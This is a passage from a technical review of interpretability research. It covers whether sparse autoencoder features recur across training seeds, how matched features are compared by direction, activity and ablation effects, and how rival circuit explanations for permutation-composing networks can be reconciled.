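To measure how much stable and unstable features contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues masked some of each, setting their strengths to zero before rebuilding the activations. They masked four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Four unstable features therefore have more total activity (0.72%) than one stable feature. Masking the stable features still lowered explained variance far more, and it also did more damage to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

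This is good evidence that rarity alone doesn't explain the weak effect of unstable features. Part of the explanation may be that stable features more often activate strongly, which the comparison doesn't fully control for. The results are also averaged over all tokens, so a feature for the opening of a few rare names could matter a good deal for predicting those names and still barely change the average loss.

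A control experiment shows that SAE training alone does not make features stable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply and unstable features dominated across a wide range of cosine cut-offs. Features from the untrained network could still receive labels with high scores, as Heap and colleagues had found for randomised Pythia models. Testing whether features recur across seeds therefore exposes a failure that can't be detected from label scores.

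### A subspace can return without its features

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features are different ways to describe structure that appears in every run, rather than noise. Their evidence is that the unstable features of different runs occupy similar parts of activation space.

They first measured how many dimensions each group uses. If the singular values of a set of directions, which measure its spread along each dimension, are s₁, s₂, … and qᵢ is sᵢ divided by their sum, then the effective rank is

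exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

The effective number of dimensions a set of feature directions occupies equals the full number if the directions spread evenly, and is lower if they concentrate in a few dimensions. For sets of equal size, it was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 80% for stable ones. The main axes of one run's unstable features captured the unstable features of other runs almost as well as they captured that run's own.

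"Lower-rank" is relative here, since 59–65% of 768 is still 450 to 500 dimensions. A random subspace of 480 dimensions would capture about 62% of the squared length of any direction on average, so two subspaces this large overlap a lot even when they are unrelated. Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence with a simple classifier, which they trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE and then applied to another. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, was about 0.73 when "unstable" meant a feature that never returned. The score was nearly the same in the new SAE as in the original, whereas calling every feature unstable would score below 0.2. So the region where unstable features lie is fairly predictable, despite the unpredictability of the individual features.

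They also built artificial data to test whether crowding in a subspace could produce this pattern. Each data point was the sum of eight features from a set of 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the 100 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly from every seed, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

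Such crowding can make features unstable, but the SAEs probably didn't recover the plane cleanly. Nearly all directions spread around a plane have a neighbour within 45 degrees, as in the earlier example of a circle with four directions, so a rotation within the plane should leave most of them matched at 0.7. The figure of 0.25 suggests that many learned features pointed partly out of the plane. The learned group still had a lower effective rank than the other features, and it overlapped across seeds more than random subspaces do. Gerasimov and colleagues present crowding as one mechanism that can cause instability and don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

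### Why the headline figures differ

The best-known results look contradictory mainly because they count different things.

| Source | Network and SAE | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, TopK, 32,768 features | Share of features matched in a second run, on both encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, TopK, 131,000 features | The same | 30% |
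| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK, 16,384 features | Average chance of a decoder match in another run | 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | The same | Share of features matched in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, TopK, 16,384 features | Mean cosine of matched pairs (PW-MCC) | 0.82 |

The closest equivalent to the 42% is the average chance of 75%, not the 52%. The 52% counts only stable features, so it excludes a feature that returns in 60% of runs, even though such a feature often counts towards the overlap between two runs. Part of the remaining gap arises because only Paulo and Belrose required the encoder to match. The networks, layers and dictionary sizes also differ.

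PW-MCC is a mean cosine similarity, so it doesn't give the share of features that returned. But Song and colleagues also published how many pairs fell into each band of similarity for two of their Pythia dictionaries. Together with the mean, those counts imply that between 54% and 83% of the pairs passed. Even the low end is above 42%, but their dictionaries were half the size and they had searched for the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC.

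The share of SAE features that return under a new seed varies with dictionary size and layer, so no single percentage describes SAEs in general. The effect of dictionary size is inconsistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and Gerasimov and colleagues found an extreme case at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where the unstable share rose from 6% with 16,384 features to 47% with 65,536. At layer 4 of GPT-2, however, the same increase in size cut the unstable share from 22% to 9%. In Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features, the unstable share was 4.2% at layer 7 and 0.5% at layer 18.

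### Whether TopK or ReLU SAEs are more stable

On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even when the numbers of active features were similar. They suggest that TopK switches features on and off abruptly, which makes it even harder to optimise a loss with many local optima. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where TopK and its variant BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC of seven designs.

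Gerasimov and colleagues report stability and reconstruction together, which does much to settle this. Every SAE in the table has 16,384 features and is trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any output below it to zero.

| SAE design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
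| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about the same number of active features, 62 and 64, the ReLU SAE is much more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructs less well. The ReLU SAE is also more stable when the two reconstruct almost equally well, by 76% to 62% at explained variances of 0.856 and 0.862. The remaining difference in reconstruction is too small to explain this gap, since, judging by the other TopK rows, lowering TopK's explained variance to 0.856 would add only about two percentage points to its stable share. However, ReLU needs 91 active features to reach this level of reconstruction, while TopK needs 32.

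Greater stability doesn't always come with worse reconstruction. JumpReLU and TopK both score 0.902 on reconstruction, but JumpReLU's share of stable features is ten percentage points higher, and it has a third as many unstable features.

Rare and inactive features may explain much of the PW-MCC result. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAEs had a long tail of features that rarely activated and matched poorly. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that Paulo and Belrose have suggested dead features, which never activate, as part of the explanation. A dead feature gets no training signal from the reconstruction, so it stays near its random starting direction and matches others only by chance. If a fifth of a dictionary's features were dead and matched with a cosine of 0.15, while the rest matched at 0.95, PW-MCC would be 0.79.

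The SAEs in the table can't have had this problem much, because Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term that revives dead features, and under 1% of the ReLU features were unstable. The best reading is that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs when nearly all their features stay in use, but that many inactive features can reverse the ranking on PW-MCC. Nobody has yet confirmed this by scoring the same SAEs both ways, and the table covers only one layer of one network.

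A smaller k also makes TopK more stable, both in the table and in Paulo and Belrose's tests. A researcher who chooses k for stability alone therefore risks getting the consistent but wrong features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe.

### Reconstruction converges before features do

Training for longer makes features more stable, but the gains shrink. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training of their main TopK SAE from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell quickly at first, reached 10% at one billion tokens, and then levelled off near 8%. The share of stable features kept rising, but more and more slowly.

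Short training is a more serious problem, because good reconstruction can hide it. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (also titled *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*) compares every similarity score with that of random dictionaries. When SAEs were trained with limited compute on stored activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of this baseline. Longer training increased the agreement between seeds on feature directions, but agreement on when features are active and what they do lagged behind.

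The baseline is well above zero because each feature gets to pick its best match from a whole dictionary. For F random directions in d dimensions, the highest cosine is roughly

√(2 log F / d)

which comes to about 0.16 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. At that baseline, a score within 1.5% of chance would be no higher than about 0.162.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) derives a more exact random baseline, within 0.03% of the measured one, and uses it to follow SAEs through training on a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations that had learned arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, when the two dictionaries were still no more alike than random ones. The similarity of TopK directions kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random score. On Pythia-410M, similarity eventually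 reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random score for SAEs of various sizes.

Those multiples don't mean that the Pythia dictionaries agreed better. In the small network the random baseline was about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times the baseline. A study should therefore report both the score and the baseline, not just their ratio.

Resampling, which gives dead features new directions during training, can also raise the similarity between runs temporarily. Liu found that it pushed similarity up to 0.888 at epoch 10, but similarity then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resampling. Measuring only at epoch 10 would have overstated the agreement that remained after further training.

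The amount of data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. For ReLU SAEs, the share rose from 28% with 5 million tokens to 47% with 50 million. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features, even though only 2% counted as shared, so agreement on a partner is much weaker evidence of a shared feature than similarity to that partner.

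These figures come from changing the amount of data, not the seed. They may also be too high as estimates for a new seed, because the runs appear to have had the same starting weights. Two of the paper's three example pairs have the same feature number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely among thousands of features if the starting weights differed. The pair numbered 2782 had an average cosine below 0.2, so its shared number can't come from both SAEs having learned the same thing.

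### Agreement that was there from the start

Shared starting weights can produce high stability scores without any tendency for training to find the same features. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a more stable design, are the clearest case. In an archetypal SAE, each direction must be a weighted average of fixed points c₁ to cᵣ taken from the data:

dᵢ = wᵢ₁c₁ + wᵢ₂c₂ + … + wᵢᵣcᵣ

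The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. The points are normally cluster averages from k-means, an algorithm that sorts activations into groups. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance away from its weighted average of the points. Each direction starts out equal to one of the points, and every run uses the same points, so all the dictionaries are identical before training.

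Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs with different starting points move closer together during training. Only stabilisation shows that the data determine the result. To test for it, they trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160M and tracked the distance between their dictionaries. They measured distance as one minus the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, averaged over features. For ordinary TopK SAEs with random starting weights, the distance fell to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. For archetypal SAEs with the usual shared start, it was zero throughout. When archetypal SAEs had random starts, the distance fell from 0.88 to 0.35, but they converged at about half the speed of TopK SAEs.

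They then separated the constraint from the starting point in another set of runs. The distances in this table use one-to-one matching.

| SAE | Images: distance | Images: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

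An ordinary TopK SAE given the same starting directions was more stable than the archetypal SAE and had better reconstruction. The shared start therefore accounts for the whole advantage, and the archetypal constraint reduced agreement. The constraint could still help elsewhere, since the tests cover photographs of rabbits and one layer of a small language model, and Brzozowski and Chung didn't search for better settings. But its defenders now need to show this with different starting points.

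Cosine similarity can add to the false agreement. If activations have a large average μ, all cluster averages point partly along μ, so any two of them look similar. Suppose every direction has length one and consists of a common part with squared length 0.36 and an individual part at right angles to it. Two directions with unrelated individual parts then have a cosine of 0.36. Brzozowski and Chung measured a mean cosine of 0.362 between the cluster averages for Pythia-160M, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the average activation. A null baseline of random directions around the origin would not reveal the problem, because those directions lack the common part.

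The archetypal studies varied the order of the training data and kept the starting directions fixed, while Paulo and Belrose, like Song and colleagues, kept the data order fixed and varied the starting weights. Both designs can be described as comparing independent runs, but only new starting weights test the main source of instability. The Gemma 2 SAEs in the Gemma Scope collection all started from one seed, so the collection alone can't show how much of a match between them comes from the shared start.

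Starting SAEs from the same weights is legitimate when the question is how features change. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) took SAEs trained on language models, continued training them on versions of those models that also process images, and compared features with the same number. They matched the full dictionaries to check that each number still referred to the same feature. But *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* reports that retraining an SAE on an unchanged network also moves its features, so a moved feature doesn't prove that the network changed.

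### What each view can claim

The one-for-one view holds for many individual features but not for whole dictionaries. In GPT-2, about half of the features return in nearly every run. These features account for most of the reconstruction and largely disappear when the network is untrained. A researcher who reports such a feature with its reappearance probability has solid evidence that it doesn't depend on one seed. With only a single run, the researcher can't tell whether a feature would return, even if it has a good label.

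Several runs can also be combined into a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from the 16,384 features most likely to return. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard tests, such as one-feature probing (0.67 compared with 0.66). But training made some of the chosen features less likely to return. The training objective therefore seems to favour some directions that other runs don't find, so selecting stable features doesn't produce a canonical list.

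The seed results favor the predictive view when the aim is reconstruction. Features that vary between runs contribute little on average to explained variance or next-token prediction, so a user who needs only reconstruction or prediction can usually work with either run's dictionary. Early in training, however, reconstruction can level off while the two runs' feature directions match no better than chance, so equal explained variance can't support a claim that the runs found the same structure.

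Only the view based on a stated transformation explains why unstable features occupy similar regions in different runs. So far, this finding applies to those features only as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues identified the subspace they occupy after comparing the runs. A stricter test would fix its dimension and a null baseline in advance, then check new seeds. Even a clear success would not justify the claim that GPT-2 has a feature for words starting with "Tor", because a second run could recover the whole subspace and still have no single feature that responds to those words.

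## Whether matched features have the same effect on the network

As Nelson and colleagues found, features that match in direction can still differ in when they are active, so they may not have the same effect on the network. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that similarity in direction and similarity in activity don't constrain each other, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. Suppose two SAEs both contain the same direction twice, as one feature active only on legal texts and another active only on medical texts. The legal feature in one SAE and the medical feature in the other have a cosine similarity of 1, yet they are never active on the same text. Ablating the legal feature would change the network's output on legal texts, while ablating the medical feature would change it on medical texts.

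### Ablating a feature and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, judges matches by their effects. The networks are two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which cut an image into a grid of patches and compute an activation for each patch at each layer. Li defines a setting as one encoder, one layer and one dictionary size. In each setting, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each and found each feature's one-to-one match, by decoder cosine, in the other four SAEs. That makes 2,560 pairs per setting. The test of a pair has four steps:

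1. Ablate the first feature by subtracting its strength times its direction from every activation at the layer. Run the later layers and record the change δ in the encoder's output.
2. Restore the original activations and ablate the match in the same way, using the strengths that the second SAE computes. Record the change δ′.
3. Compute the output error over 500 images that trained neither SAE, ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖².
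4. Pass the pair if ε is at most 0.25.

At that bound, the difference between the two changes is half the size of the first change, so a matched feature with exactly the same effect at half the strength would barely pass. Li developed the test in a separate setting and fixed the bound before measuring the three below.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Active features per patch | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
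|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 79% | 70% |

The fourth column counts pairs whose decoder and encoder cosines both exceed the usual cut-off, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's rule for a shared feature. No pair below the cut-off passed in these settings. Of the pairs above it, 41% failed at DINOv2 layer 6, 21% in SigLIP and 11% at DINOv2 layer 11. A count of shared features based on weights alone would therefore include many pairs that don't have the same effect on the network.

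Even the 12% is far above chance, since almost no pairs passed in Li's three controls. Li matched features into SAEs with random, untrained directions, and none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. In two of the settings, Li also trained SAEs on random activations with the same covariance as the real ones, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. After the main results, Li added a control that shuffled the matches among trained features, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed.

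Two altered copies of each SAE show what the test is sensitive to. Every pair passed when the features were reordered and rescaled, as it should. No pair passed when the encoder weights were shuffled among the features, even though the decoder directions were unchanged and every pair therefore had a decoder cosine of 1.

It's harder to say why the pass rate varies so much. The layer 6 SAEs have by far the most active features, but they also differ in layer and dictionary size, so the comparison can't separate these effects. All the SAEs trained on only 4,000 images, or roughly a million activations. Ghosh and colleagues found that language-model SAEs share many more features when they train on more data, so these pass rates may be lower than they would be with more data. The choice of bound matters less. In analyses added later, pass rates ranged from 7.5% to 61% with a bound of 0.1 and from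 16% to 75% with a bound of 0.5, and the settings stayed in the same order.

### Why a cosine of 0.7 is not enough

Li also measures the same error at the edited layer, before the later layers run. The main results were already known when Li added this analysis, but its formula follows from simple geometry. Let the two features have unit directions d and d′ with cosine c, and strengths zₜ and z′ₜ on patch t. The squared difference between what they contribute to that patch's activation is

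‖z′ₜd′ − zₜd‖² = z′ₜ² + zₜ² − 2c zₜz′ₜ

Summing over patches and dividing by the first feature's total, Σzₜ², gives

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here r = √(Σz′ₜ² / Σzₜ²) is the size of the second feature's activity relative to the first's. The activation cosine ρ = Σzₜz′ₜ / √(Σzₜ² Σz′ₜ²) is 1 if the features are active on the same patches in the same proportions, and 0 if they are never active together.

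For a given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². A layer error of 0.25 or less therefore requires cρ to be at least √0.75, or about 0.866. The product can be below this threshold even when both cosines are high. If both are 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the error is at least 0.34.

If two features have a decoder cosine of 0.7, the customary cut-off, the layer error is at least 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, even if ρ is 1. The error is that low only if the second feature is 0.7 times as strong as the first. If the two are equally strong on every patch, the error is 0.60. The cut-off can separate real matches from chance ones, but passing it doesn't mean that two features make the same edit.

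Steering requires a less exact match. If a researcher adds a feature's direction at the same fixed strength everywhere, it doesn't matter when the feature would have been active. Then r and ρ are both 1, the layer error is 2(1 − c), and a decoder cosine c of 0.875 is enough to keep the error to 0.25.

These bounds apply at the edited layer, not at the output, because later layers may remove or amplify the difference between two features. For example, the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are at right angles, but if later layers depend only on the first coordinate, equal amounts of either have the same effect on the output.

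Later layers have less scope to compensate for differences in activity. Write s for the cosine between the two ablations' effects on the output, pooled over all inputs. The same arithmetic as before shows that passing the output test requires s to be at least 0.866. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that if the rest of the network is linear, with matrix J,

s = ρ · cos(Jd, Jd′)

The matrix can change the angle between the directions, but s can't exceed ρ. In this case, a pair needs an activation cosine of at least 0.866 to pass, whatever its directions. This is only an approximation for real networks, because their later layers aren't linear. The formula also treats each activation separately, but attention combines information from different patches or tokens.

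### Predicting the result at the edited layer

Running the later layers for every ablation is slow, so Li tried to predict which pairs would pass. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li fitted both thresholds in the development setting, and the decoder threshold is far stricter than the usual 0.7. The layer rule, which Li added after the main results, predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25.

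| Setting | Errors if every pair gets the more common result | Errors of the cosine rule | Errors of the layer rule (added later) | Pairs on which two halves of the images disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 57 | 34 | 28 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 66 | 23 | 41 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 770 | 86 | 34 | 46 |

All figures are out of 2,560 pairs. The last column gives the number of pairs for which the output test gave different results on two halves of the scoring images. The layer rule made about as many errors as expected from this noise. It also made fewer errors than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features, both of which Li added later.

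Activity seems to supply much of the information. Li removed direction from the layer error by setting c to 1, then refitted the threshold and used new images. The errors were 33, 54 and 37, compared with 42, 27 and 28 for the full formula, so ignoring direction helped slightly in one setting and hurt in the other two. But because Li had already matched the pairs by direction, this doesn't mean that activity alone would find good matches among thousands of candidates.

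The layer rule can still be wrong for reasons other than noise. Li used a third set of images to rescore eight pairs on which the rule and the output test had consistently disagreed, and one disagreement clearly persisted. That pair comfortably passed the layer rule with an error of 0.178 but failed the output test with an error of 0.451. Such cases appear to be rare, and at DINOv2 layer 6 the layer rule added only 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with about 1.08 for the output test. Researchers could therefore screen pairs with the layer rule and reserve the output test for edits whose final effect matters.

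### When one feature corresponds to several

A pair might fail because the second SAE has split the feature into parts. Li tested this with two replacements built from several features. Greedy selection picked features from the second SAE one at a time, up to a limit of eight, choosing whichever brought the sum closest to the first feature's contribution. Ridge regression fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features. Li then ablated the replacement instead of the single matched feature.

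| Setting | Passes with the match | Passes with greedy selection | Passes with ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 1,790 | 1,795 | 1,852 |

The replacements helped very little. Among the pairs with at least one cosine at or below 0.7, replacements fitted by ridge regression passed for 2 of 2,048, 4 of 1,222 and 11 of 544. For most of these pairs, greedy selection chose no features, because no feature in the second SAE approximated the first feature's contribution noticeably better than leaving the activations unchanged did.

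Splitting into a few parts therefore can't explain most of the failures. The result also limits what we can conclude from the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2. If two dictionaries span the same subspace, features from the second can be combined to rebuild any direction in it, but to replace a feature from the first, the combination must also be active at the right times and strengths. In Li's SAEs, weighted sums of features rarely met this condition. Li didn't measure subspaces, though, and the same test on GPT-2 could give a different result.

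Even so, a comparison of whole dictionaries has to allow for splits. Suvorikova and colleagues do this with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution of mass onto another. Each feature's mass is its average squared strength, as a share of the dictionary's total. A plan P lists how much mass moves from feature j in one dictionary to feature k in the other, and the method minimises

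Σ Pⱼₖ · 2(1 − ρⱼₖ)

plus a small penalty that makes the solution unique. All of each feature's mass must leave, and each feature in the second dictionary must receive exactly its own share. The cost can also use decoder directions instead of activity.

Suppose a feature splits into two features with the same direction, one covering 75% of its squared activity and the other 25%. One-to-one matching would pair the original with the larger part and leave the smaller part unmatched. By Li's formula, the larger part alone has a layer error of exactly 0.25, the share of activity it misses, so it would just pass. Transport sends 75% of the original's mass to the larger part and 25% to the smaller. It handles absorption similarly. If a "Paris" feature has absorbed part of the activity of a "capital city" feature, the plan sends the corresponding share of the general feature's mass to "Paris".

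These shares hold only when the features involved are considered in isolation, and Suvorikova and colleagues warn that the interpretation depends on this restriction. In a full dictionary, the same mass is divided among all the features. They compared SAEs from different seeds on four language models and found that low-activity features accounted for a substantial part of the mismatch in larger dictionaries. Their confidence intervals cover costs based on activity or direction, but not costs based on the effects of ablation.

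### Matching by meaning

Li had also planned to name features after the objects they respond to and check whether pairs that pass keep their meaning. Li couldn't make this comparison because more than nine in ten features had no suitable name among the annotated objects. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) compare features by meaning. They represent each feature by the activations on which it is strongest, weighted by its strength. The distance between two features is the least movement needed to turn one weighted collection into the other. They use optimal transport to compare two individual features, whereas Suvorikova and colleagues use it to match whole dictionaries.

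They matched features between layers of one network, not between seeds, and used a language model to judge whether the labels of matched features were similar. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the model judged the labels similar for 59% of the matches, compared with 20% when features were matched by the cosine similarity of their directions. The Gemma SAEs they used all started from the same seed, which should, if anything, have helped the methods based on direction.

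Cao and colleagues also replaced features in one layer's reconstruction with their matches from the other layer and measured the next-token loss. The loss was 2.7478 when features were matched by meaning and 2.7477 when they were matched by direction. The direction matches did just as well despite having much less similar labels, so the test is weak evidence that either set preserves function. Because the loss is averaged over all tokens, replacing a rarely active feature hardly changes it. Li's test is more sensitive because it divides each error by the feature's own effect. Substituting randomly matched features would show how much difference the loss can detect.

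### What is still untested in language models

The evidence from language models on whether matched features have the same effect is only indirect. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* masks groups of stable and unstable features, but doesn't use this to compare a feature's effect with that of its match. In *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, functional agreement between seeds lags behind agreement on directions, so agreement on directions is not enough to infer functional agreement.

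*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of features across SAE families, which are collections of SAEs trained with different recipes. It studies features that respond to a single word and its variants, so features can be matched by word. Ablating such a feature significantly lowered the network's score for its word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE. But the lasting effect depended on the family. With Llama Scope SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its earlier rank 96–98% of the time, whereas the network compensated less well for the loss of features from Gemma Scope and BatchTopK SAEs. Features for the same word can therefore play different roles, although changing the SAE family alters far more than changing the seed.

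A feature can also reappear reliably across seeds without having the role researchers assign to it. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, studied the language model Qwen3-4B before and after training on mathematics. They used crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that learn one shared set of features for two networks. Features specific to one version of the model reappeared across seeds, but in 100 paired ablations their effect on the task was not detectably more specific than that of random controls of the same size. Li's test wouldn't reveal this problem, because two features with the same negligible effect can pass it.

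A direct test would apply Li's four steps to a language model's next-token scores, using the larger TopK dictionaries common for language models. An anonymous 2026 paper, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, seems to come closest. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it compares matching methods, including cosine similarity and optimal transport, using ablation effects and substitution tests. That description gives no results, so it doesn't show whether language-model features that match across seeds would pass as often as Li's, or whether the layer error would predict the outcome as well.

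## Whether two different circuits for one behaviour are one finding

Researchers often try to explain a behaviour by finding its circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that they think produces it. A second search often finds a different circuit that passes the same tests. A mismatch between circuits can be harder to interpret than one between features, because a circuit is a claim about both which parts matter and how they work together.

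### Three accounts of networks that combine shuffles

One dispute concerns networks small enough for researchers to examine every weight. These networks learn to combine permutations, or reorderings. Take the six ways to shuffle three cards. Doing one shuffle after another always amounts to one of the six, and every shuffle has one that undoes it, so the six form a group, which mathematicians call S₃. Write xy for shuffle y followed by shuffle x. The network receives x and y and has to give xy a higher score than any other member of the group. It has one hidden layer, and neuron i adds

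uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)]

to the score of each candidate answer z. Training sets the values of lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ, and an explanation has to say how they produce the right answer.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm based on representations, which assign each member of a group a matrix so that multiplying matrices matches combining members. In S₃, the group of shuffles of three cards, each shuffle x corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners of an equilateral triangle, so a 2 × 2 matrix ρ(x) can represent it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) summarise the proposed steps in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. The network turns x and y into ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and scores each possible answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xyz⁻¹). For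 S₃, the trace is 2 when z is correct and −1 or 0 otherwise.

Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the setup for shuffles of five and six items in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) and reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons sort shuffles into cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the card in position 1 to position 3. To test whether xy belongs to this coset, a neuron can give y the value −2, 0 or 2 according to where y sends the card in position 1, and give x the value 2, 0 or −2 according to which position x moves to position 3. The two values sum to zero exactly when the card ends up in position 3. ReLU removes negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects those cases. When either neuron is active, the card has ended up somewhere else, and the output weights lower the score of every z that would put it in position 3. Nine such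 tests, one for each pair of start and end positions, leave only the correct shuffle.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. The matrices of a representation permute a small set of vectors, which for S₃ are the triangle's three corners. Each neuron handles one pair of corners, b and b′, and all the neurons in a circuit share a direction a. If the corners have length one, adding up the nine pairs gives

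score of z = C − (3/2) Σ ReLU[a·(Mb − b)], with M = ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)

where the sum runs over the corners b and C is a constant. When z = xy, M leaves every corner in place and the sum is zero. Any other z moves at least one corner further along a, provided a isn't at right angles to a side of the triangle, so its score is lower.

Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have the new structure exactly when they combine the entries of a single representation's matrices and are constant on cosets, the two properties identified in the earlier papers. Their account also explains why, for shuffles of five items (S₅), networks learn one representation much more often than another, although both use 4 × 4 matrices. A circuit for the more common one needs 25 neurons because its smallest set of vectors has five members, while the other's smallest set has ten, so its circuit needs 100.

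### Judging an account by what it can prove

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with causal interventions, in which they changed a network's internal values and observed the output. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network they knew the coset account couldn't describe, and got results in the same direction. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the account, although different results could have counted against it.

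They therefore asked how much accuracy they could prove from each account, in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. For each pair of inputs, find a lower limit on the correct answer's lead over every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead exceeds this limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

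A wrong explanation can make the bounds too loose to prove anything, but it can't produce a false guarantee. A good explanation should also make the check faster, since running the network on all 14,400 input pairs for S₅ gives its exact accuracy without any explanation. In the account by Wu and colleagues, the correct answer's lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so one run of the idealised network is enough to find it.

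"Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations" reports results for 100 networks trained on the group S₅. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average. A proof based on the paper's account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of those networks lacked part of the proposed structure, such as neurons for some pairs of vectors. A proof based on the coset account gave a lower bound of 0% accuracy for every network. This isn't strong evidence against the coset account, because the account leaves many weights unspecified and the proof had to assume the worst about them.

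The two earlier findings therefore don't refute each other. Both properties held in every network that Wu and colleagues examined, and together they describe more than either does alone. Only the claims about the whole algorithm, which neither paper fully explained, need revising. Researchers who compared only the names of the algorithms would have recorded a failed replication and missed that both properties held.

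### Thousands of explanations for one small network

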